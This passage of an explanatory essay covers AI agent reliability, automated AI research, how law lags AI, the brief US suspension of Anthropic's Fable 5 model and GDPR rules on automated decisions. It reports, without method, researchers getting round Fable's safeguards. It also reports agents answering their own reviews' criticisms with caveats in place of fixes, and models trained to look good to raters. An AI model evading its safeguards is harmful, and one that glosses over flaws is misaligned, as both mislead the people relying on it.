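| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

That extra accuracy may come slowly. In an interview excerpted in the forum thread *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had added two or three nines in his roughly five years there. At that pace, moving from the top row of the table to the bottom would take three to five years.

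But this calculation assumes that nobody notices a mistake until the end. An agent could instead check each step and redo it once if it fails the check. If the check catches every mistake, a step goes wrong only when both attempts fail, and the agent completes all 100 steps 99% of the time. If the check catches nine mistakes in ten, the agent succeeds about 90% of the time, and if it catches half, 60%, compared with 37% without checks.

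The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, at 17 million lines of Lean. With one uncorrected mistake per million lines, the chance of getting every line right would be about one in 24 million. Claude could produce a correct proof of that length because Lean rejects wrong steps, which gave Claude a chance to fix them.

Retrying helps less when an agent makes the same mistake every time, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks. A second copy of the model may also approve a mistake for the same reason the first copy made it. Some steps, such as emailing a customer, allow only one attempt.

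The strongest data on reliability come from Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who writes the newsletter AI as Normal Technology with Sayash Kapoor. His team measured whether AI agents give consistent results, cope with small changes in their surroundings, detect their own failures, and fail in ways that people can repair. His July conference talk, published there as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

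Narayanan gives the example of an agent that is 70% accurate. If it always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. If it has a 30% chance of failing on any task, someone has to check all its work. He concludes that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or run without supervision. This is a good reason to expect people to supervise important work closely for now. But the argument depends on reliability improving slowly, and nothing in his data suggests a limit to how reliable agents can become.

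### When nobody can check the answer

Automatic checks also help companies train better models. Chan and colleagues explain that in mathematics and coding, models make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. A proof checker or software tests can check a vast number of attempts without a person. Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

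Much of the work in law, management and politics is hard to check automatically. Software can confirm that a legal brief cites real cases and quotes them accurately. But it may not become clear whether a contract clause protects the client until a dispute ten years later, and most clauses never reach a court. A manager never learns how well a rejected job applicant would have done. Two voters can agree about what a tax did to growth and inequality and still disagree about whether it worked, so an automatic check on tax policy would have to adopt one side's values.

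Companies can train models on experts' ratings instead, but this rewards work that looks good to the expert. For example, reviewers overrated AI-written research proposals until other researchers carried them out. Williams raises the possibility that AI models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, but struggle to plan a wedding, because that ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

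This argument explains the uneven results of 2026 better than any other, but it is a weaker basis for predicting that people will keep making the decisions that are hard to check. Human managers' decisions are hard to check too, and a company that can't measure whether its managers choose well also can't show that an AI system would choose worse. If the AI system is much cheaper, the company may hand over the decisions without ever finding out which chooses better.

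### Judgement about what is worth doing

An agent also has to decide which line of work to pursue. Peter Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took two unpublished AI papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, and asked the papers' authors to write down the central questions. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer them. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't online. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed what the agents wrote.

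The human reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan describe what the team found in the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. The agents ran automated reviews of their own work, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, and responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

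Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them, and the team still differs over whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their early ideas. One reader objected that deciding when to explore and when to stop may depend as much on the software that runs the agent as on the model. If so, better software might fix some of these faults quickly.

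*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an earlier attempt with similar results. Six agents, working in a chain, tried to produce four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the work, and the fourth produced a paper that a venue for AI-written research accepted. The agents fell back on habits from their training data and drifted from the original plan when it became difficult to carry out.

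People supplied the question in the Princeton test. Finding a question worth six days of work is harder, and the year's best results in mathematics give little evidence that AI systems can do it. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described Levent Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

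Choosing a research problem takes skills such as guessing which questions will produce results, and AI systems may well acquire them. The choice also depends on what people care about. Greater intelligence can't by itself settle whether a laboratory should work on malaria or baldness. An AI system could still make that choice, perhaps sensibly, but people would have no obligation to accept its priorities.

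### Learning on the job and handling objects

In ordinary use, a model's internal numbers stay fixed once training ends, so an agent can keep notes during a month-long project but doesn't get better at the work the way a new employee does. The notes have limits too. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents' memory and grasp of context got worse over long tasks.

Narayanan hypothesizes that this holds back creativity too. He says a person stuck on a problem can sleep on it and come back with a better way of picturing it, but today's systems cannot. He also said in July that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the surprising connections between distant fields that mark great discoveries, with a few possible exceptions in areas such as Erdős's problems. This claim was too strong even then, because the unit distance disproof in May depended on such a connection. Claude's part in the Riemann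 proof makes it harder still to treat these cases as minor exceptions.

LeCun's larger objection is that text is the wrong thing to learn from. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent machine needs a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the effects of its actions before it takes them. A person knows that pulling the bottom tin out of a stack will make the stack fall, without having read about it. In LeCun's design, the machine learns largely by watching. It predicts the important features of what comes next and ignores details such as how each leaf on a tree moves.

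He often supports this with an estimate of how much children see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes, similar to the amount of text used to train a very large language model. The comparison is suggestive, but bytes are a crude measure of learning, because much of what a child sees is repetition and blind children also learn how objects behave.

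Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the company World Labs, argues in *From Words to Worlds* (2025) that AI lacks spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space. She reports that leading models rarely did better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size.

Neither LeCun nor Li thinks machines will always have these weaknesses, and both are building systems meant to overcome them. They object to relying on language models alone, and their objection would be much weaker if companies combined language models with world models. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher with comparatively long timelines, expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

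Poor physical understanding matters a great deal for a system meant to run a chemistry laboratory or care for a patient, but much less for one that writes software, trades shares or manages a company through email. GPT-6.2 designed working proteins without handling a molecule, though the designs still had to be tested in a real laboratory. The need to run experiments limits people as well as AI systems. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of volunteers, and a better model can't make a patient's disease progress faster.

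### Slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known argument is that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, rather than a separate, highly autonomous species. They made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They still expect AI to transform society, and their argument would hold even if AI systems became far more capable.

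In his July talk, Narayanan divided that transformation into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn the models into products, some people start using them, and organisations rebuild themselves around what the technology makes possible. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric generator gained little. They needed about 40 years to learn that electricity let them put power wherever they wanted and lay out the factory around an assembly line. Narayanan says the last stage has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering.

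Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. Writing and debugging made up perhaps a third of the work. If AI eliminated that third and left the rest unchanged, engineers would work only 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other two parts may be growing, since more code means more to plan and check.

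His other examples are about employment. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown. The number of human translators has stayed about the same, although AI almost matched them nearly ten years ago. These cases are good evidence that a job can survive after machines learn its main task, but weaker evidence that people still make the decisions, because a radiologist could keep her job while approving nearly everything the software finds.

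People can also hand over decisions without reorganising anything, as a programmer does by switching on automatic approval. The sharp rise in Anthropic's automation index suggests that AI companies have moved fastest. They already have the computers, the expertise and a strong commercial reason to automate. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event expected significant friction in getting the best models into armies, governments and companies. A laboratory that uses its own model to build the next one avoids most of that friction.

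Narayanan said that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be dystopian even if the systems behaved well. He said preventing it would take hard political work, so he doesn't claim that institutions will keep people in charge automatically. In October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), he still presented AI as similar to earlier revolutionary technologies. His case for slow economic change is strong, but as a forecast of how much AI will decide by 2031, it depends partly on people choosing to follow his advice.

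He also makes an exception. His framework applies until there is some break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

### Could AI research by AI remove the limits?

Suppose AI systems did all of a company's research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software would let the company run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers would improve the software again. But good ideas usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

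Chan and colleagues compare these two effects using a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r. Roughly speaking, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If r is below 1, each round of improvement produces too little extra research to sustain the pace, and progress fades. At 1, the pace holds steady, and above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there.

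This condition comes from a standard model of economic growth:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much faster discoveries come when there are more researchers. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). That rate rises as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

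Chan and colleagues cite estimates from Ho and Whitfill with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

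That timetable rests on very uncertain estimates. The 90% intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress would fade. A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of discovery, which is odd because researchers often duplicate one another's work. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

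The data behind r are also indirect, because Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area. Their data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress they credit to better ideas may have come from more computing power, which would make their estimate of r too high. Their measure of progress also leaves out much of what companies do to improve a model after its initial training, which could make the estimate too low.

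### Four things that could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions. The first is diminishing returns, which the parameter r is meant to capture. Researchers have checked growth models of this kind mainly against economies growing by a few per cent a year. AI companies could suddenly have the equivalent of millions of researchers, and nobody knows whether these models would still hold.

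Computing power is another limit, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If useful tests must grow in step with the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone cannot produce explosive progress. More efficient software wouldn't solve this, because it would reduce the computing power needed for the tests and the largest models in the same proportion. But if small experiments predict well what will work at full size, a fixed number of computers could support much faster research. Data could also run short. After 2028, the amount of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress, though this matters less where models can learn from automatic checks.

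Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. If AI did half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole would go only about twice as fast. If it did 90% of the work that much faster, the whole would go about nine times as fast. The remaining tasks therefore matter more as automation spreads. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation could overcome this limit, but they say there are no data on which tasks will remain hard or how much they will slow the rest.

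Finally, some processes take time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If progress were ten times faster, what now takes a year would take five weeks, so companies would have to shorten their training runs or make most of their improvements to models they had already trained. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how far either approach could go.

Companies hold much of the missing information, such as how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. At Anthropic, METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae. But METR has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Zvi notes that Anthropic's redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks.

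Experts are divided over the chance of explosive growth. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers in August and September 2025. Academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at leading AI companies did. Company researchers may know more about what their systems can do, or they may be more inclined to believe in the project they work on. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and they all spoke before the results of 2026. In Patel's November debate, Erdil put the chance of an explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, put it above 50%.

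The calculation with r also can't show that AI systems will acquire good research judgement, because it starts from full automation and so assumes they already have whatever judgement AI research requires. Narayanan notes that a company could claim self-improvement for a system that merely generates many small changes, tests them automatically and keeps those that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". He expects this to make models faster and cheaper to run but not much more creative. Automation could come soon and help with the other limits if AI research needs little more than such testing, but if it needs the judgement that the agents lacked in the Princeton test, the loop may not start until someone solves that problem.

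### Competence and permission

Almost none of these obstacles affects the weak reading, in which a system produces an idea or action that nobody specified. An unreliable system can still produce useful ideas if someone can recognise them and discard the rest.

These obstacles matter most for the middle reading, in which an agent completes a project from a brief request. The agent has to recover from its mistakes, abandon approaches that aren't working and tell good results from poor ones. Where software can check the work, AI systems are already overcoming these obstacles, and there is little reason to expect them to last until 2031. In law or management, agents may also carry out whole projects by then, but a person would still need to judge the results, and that review could use up much of the time saved. Projects that depend on laboratories or patients will be slower still.

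The strong reading requires a system that chooses its own problems and acts alone. Poor judgement would make such a system less useful, but it wouldn't stop anyone from running one. Someone could give a current agent a bank account, tell it to find something worth doing and never check on it. The results would probably be poor, which is a good reason not to try it. That reason will weaken as agents improve, and whether they act alone will depend more on what their owners and the law allow.

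## Why does law lag behind AI, and by how much?

Many people who expect AI systems to act independently within a few years also think legislatures are too slow to have much influence over it. Scholars worried about this lag long before ChatGPT, and they have offered two explanations for it.

David Collingridge described one reason law lags behind technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which course would be better. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

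CFC gases are a good example of this lag. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a safe coolant for refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which no regulator in 1930 could have guessed. By then the gases were in fridges and spray cans worldwide, and governments took another 13 years to agree on a treaty to limit them.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave the other explanation in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He describes a pacing problem with two parts. Legislators write most laws as if technology will stand still, and the institutions that could update those laws are getting slower while technology speeds up. For example, a 1986 US law let the government obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Few people kept emails that long when storage was expensive, but the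 rule stayed on the books after most people started keeping everything.

Collingridge explains why a government might not know what to do, and Marchant explains why a government that does know might still take years to act. AI agents raise both problems. In 2021 nobody could have written sensible rules for an agent that buys birthday presents, and companies have since connected such agents to their customers' email accounts and bank cards.

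### Where the time goes

The lag consists of several delays. Someone has to notice a problem, and enough people have to agree that it needs a new law. Officials draft the law and a legislature passes it. Engineers then write technical standards that tell companies in detail how to comply, and the government hires people to enforce the rules. After that, courts decide what disputed words in the law mean.

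The length of each delay depends on the problem. An app that makes fake nude pictures of schoolgirls causes an outcry within days. Hiring software that marks down older applicants could run for years before anyone notices, because a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. A faster vote in parliament wouldn't help her, and it would do little for the schoolgirls if the government had no one to enforce the law.

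### Eighty months in Brussels

The European Union's AI Act is useful for measuring these delays because it covers most uses of AI and its dates are public. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that selects job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an early legal analysis, called this the first stage in a potentially long process, and it did prove long. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both had to agree to the text.

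The Commission's draft classified AI systems by their use. Software built to rank job applicants was high-risk, but a model that could rank applicants, write poems and debug code had no clear place in the scheme because it had no single use. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a model of this kind, on 30 November 2022. The Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard, described the omission of such models as a significant hole in the draft.

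ChatGPT only partly surprised European policymakers. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) both say it caught them off guard. But by late 2022 the member states had already agreed to put some duties on the makers of general-purpose systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. They formally adopted that position in December 2022 (*Taxonomy to Regulation*, 2024), only days after ChatGPT's release, so they can hardly have written it in response.

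ChatGPT's popularity had more effect on Parliament, whose June 2023 position added separate rules for the underlying models. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

The EU's slowness helped here. If it had passed the Commission's draft within a year, its new AI law would have contained nothing about the models behind ChatGPT, and the EU would have had to start amending it almost at once. The Berkman Klein Center credits the EU's multi-stage process with giving Parliament the chance to add rules for those models. The timing was lucky, though, because a surprise in January 2024 would have come just too late for the law to address it.

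The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking the model rules until August 2026. The EU therefore took 32 months from ChatGPT's release to impose duties on its maker, and 44 months to be able to fine it for a breach.

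The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a second law postponed them on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement mainly to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules.

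| Stage of the high-risk rules | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | April 2021 to December 2023 | 32 |
| Final text, votes and publication | December 2023 to August 2024 | 8 |
| Preparation time in the original Act | August 2024 to August 2026 | 24 |
| Extra preparation time | August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 |

Half of the 80 months fall after the Act became law. The negotiation, which is usually what people have in mind when they complain about slow legislatures, took only 32 months. Even if it had gone faster, the Act would still have needed standards and inspectors.

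The Act's drafting may have caused some of the later delay. The German IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the original date practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has postponed them without fixing this. If she is right, the same problem could return in 2027. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will start even if the standards are late again, unless the EU passes another postponement.

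If the length of task AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, it would double about nine times in the 64 months between the Act's proposal and the original date for its high-risk rules, and more than eleven times in the 80 months to the new date. This growth affects some rules more than others. A ban on social scoring makes as much sense for a model that can work for a week as for one that can work for a minute. The rules most at risk of becoming outdated are those that depend on how much a system does alone, such as the requirement that people oversee high-risk systems.

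### Slower and faster laws

Britain's Online Safety Act, which makes websites deal with illegal content and protect children, became law in October 2023, 54 months after the government published its plans in April 2019. The EU published its first detailed plans for AI in February 2020, and its AI Act came into force, also 54 months later.

Britain then moved faster. Ofcom, the communications regulator, already existed and had spent years preparing, while many EU countries still had to decide who would enforce the AI Act. The British duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and the main duties on protecting children took effect that July.

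Narrower laws take much less time. The table counts from the first published draft of each law, which leaves out earlier discussion.

| Law | First draft | Duties or changes apply | Months | Seven-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 | 11.4 |
| UK Online Safety Act, child protection | May 2021 | July 2025 | 50 | 7.1 |
| US Take It Down Act, removal of images | June 2024 | May 2026 | 23 | 3.3 |
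| California's companion chatbot law | January 2025 | January 2026 | 11 | 1.6 |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 | 1.1 |
| China's generative AI rules | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 0.6 |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. It became law 11 months after senators first introduced it, and platforms then had a year to set up a process for removing such images quickly. California's law covers chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Their operators must make clear that the user isn't talking to a person and have a procedure for users who mention suicide.

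China's ministries were even faster, issuing rules on deepfakes in November 2022, a few days before ChatGPT came out. Ministries can make such rules without a legislative vote, though Chun and colleagues say companies, academics and think tanks help shape them.

The Digital Omnibus shows that the EU can also be quick. Its institutions needed 39 months to bring the AI Act into force, but they reached a deal on the Omnibus in less than six months (Fazlioglu, 2026, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). They had a deadline in August, and *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that both industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready. The Omnibus delayed the rules on hiring software by 16 months. It also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, and that ban has applied since 2 December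 2026, within about a year of the first draft. The ban was easier to agree on, and companies need much less guidance to obey it.

### Is law really chasing technology?

Some legal scholars think the picture of law trailing behind technology is misleading. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at UNSW Sydney, argues in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that most law applies to new technology without any change. She would rather ask which particular legal problem a technology has created, and she distinguishes four:

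- People can do something new that needs a rule of its own, as with apps that undress people in photographs.
- Nobody can tell how an existing rule applies to the new technology.
- A rule covers too much or too little, as the Commission's draft did when it sorted AI systems only by their use.
- The reason for a rule has disappeared, as happened to the 1986 rule on old emails.

Identifying the specific problem behind a lag in the law shows who could fix it. A court can decide how an existing rule applies, for example, but banning a new kind of app usually takes a legislature.

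In *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University objects to the idea that law races to catch up with technology, because it treats technology as a force that develops by itself. She argues that law helps shape technology from the beginning, and that legislators and judges choose whether to treat an invention as something new. AI supports her argument in at least one respect, since copyright, privacy and export law affected which models companies built and where they offered them well before any country had an AI act.

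Contract, negligence and fraud law apply to a technology from the day it appears. Someone who clones a grandson's voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings commits fraud, whether or not the country has an AI law. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Less than three weeks later, the US communications regulator ruled that a 1991 law on artificial voices in automated calls also covered AI voices. In June 2023, a New York judge used an old court rule to fine two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

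Regulators can also use older laws against AI companies. Italy's data protection authority used EU privacy law from 2016 to block ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release. According to *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024), the authority held that OpenAI had collected personal data unlawfully and had no way to check users' ages. OpenAI made changes, and the service returned about a month later.

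Broad wording helps laws last. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy", so it can cover agents that companies released after legislators wrote it.

The critics are right that older law applies to new technology, but it works best after the harm, when a particular victim can identify a particular wrongdoer. It gives companies reasons to be careful but seldom requires them to test a model before release. It also does little for the older applicant, who doesn't know that the software marked her down. Marchant's problem remains for harms that are hard to see or too large to compensate afterwards.

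### Speed or disagreement?

The United States has no general federal law on AI. Disagreement in Congress about much of AI policy explains this better than slowness does. When members agreed about fake intimate images, Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 11 months, with a House vote of 409 to 2.

The main disagreement is over pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The Trump administration and many AI companies want a single national standard because they think fifty different sets of rules would hold the industry back. Opponents in both parties don't want to give up state protections when Congress has put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill.

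President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the White House also asked Congress to legislate and published its recommendations in March 2026.

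States have kept passing laws in the meantime. Utah passed the first state law specifically about generative AI. It took effect in May 2024 and required companies to tell customers, if asked, that they were dealing with an AI system. Colorado passed a much broader law that month, covering AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. In August 2025 its legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, so the EU is not alone in finding such rules hard to put into practice.

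California lost a year in regulating the most powerful AI models because its governor and legislature wanted different rules. It is the clearest example of delay caused by disagreement rather than slowness. In 2024 the legislature took about seven months, and ten major revisions by Chun and colleagues' count, to pass a safety bill for these models, which the governor vetoed. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

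Disagreement and speed affect each other, since a compromise that takes three years may regulate the AI of three years ago. But a faster procedure wouldn't have settled whether Congress should override the states.

### How the government shut down Fable in a day

Governments can also act without passing a law. For example, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. In June 2026 newspapers reported this as a government freeze, as in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

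On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards against hacking. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round some of the safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration.

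On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes. The formal order came at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., about a day after Amazon's warning.

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The order was an "is informed" letter, in which officials privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately,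 whereas an ordinary rule would first go out for public comment, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The department had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Export law was an awkward fit for Fable because the model stays on Anthropic's computers when a person abroad uses it, and only its answers go abroad. The rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". It also notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals everywhere. A legal technology company challenged the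 order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, and that assessing models was the job of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger.

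People still dispute how serious the danger was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. She was in a better position than most to judge, although Anthropic had chosen to show her the report.

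The controls lasted 18 days. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and work with the government on future releases, and the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

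An executive order from the same month set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew what tools his bureau had. That makes the scheme less voluntary in practice. In June, one person familiar with the episode had told Axios that the letter to Anthropic was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer defy the White House.

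Officials could move this fast because Congress had given them a broad power eight years earlier, for other purposes. But no statute set out how dangerous a model must be before the government can withdraw it, who has to examine the evidence, or how a company can appeal. Companies therefore could not predict when officials would act or what evidence officials would need. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a process set out in law, and Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should write one. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

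## Who answers for what an AI system decides or invents?

When US officials wanted Fable withdrawn, they knew whom to write to, because one company had made the model and could switch it off. It is harder to say who is responsible when an AI agent turns down a job applicant, signs a bad contract or designs a drug. Legislators and judges developed most of the relevant law when only people did these things, so they could assume that a person had made each decision and could explain it, and that a person had thought of each invention.

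AI agents make both assumptions harder to maintain well before the agents are independent in the strong sense. An agent that completes a project from a brief request may make hundreds of choices its user never sees.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has covered automated decisions since 2018, years before ChatGPT. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. An example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

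A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision.

In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), its first interpretation of Article 22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder to use the word "solely" as a loophole. A bank might, for example, have an employee click "refuse" whenever the computer recommended it. In the case, a lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, an agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but called the details a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information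 and that the lenders made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. If only the refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender generally would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

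By the same reasoning, an AI agent that ranks job applicants may be making the decision even if a manager signs the rejection letters. But the judgment sets no threshold for how closely the manager has to follow the ranking, and a rejected applicant has little chance of finding out how closely the manager followed it. Article 22 also covers only decisions about particular people. If an agent recommends closing a factory, 300 workers may lose their jobs without the agent having made a decision about any of them individually.

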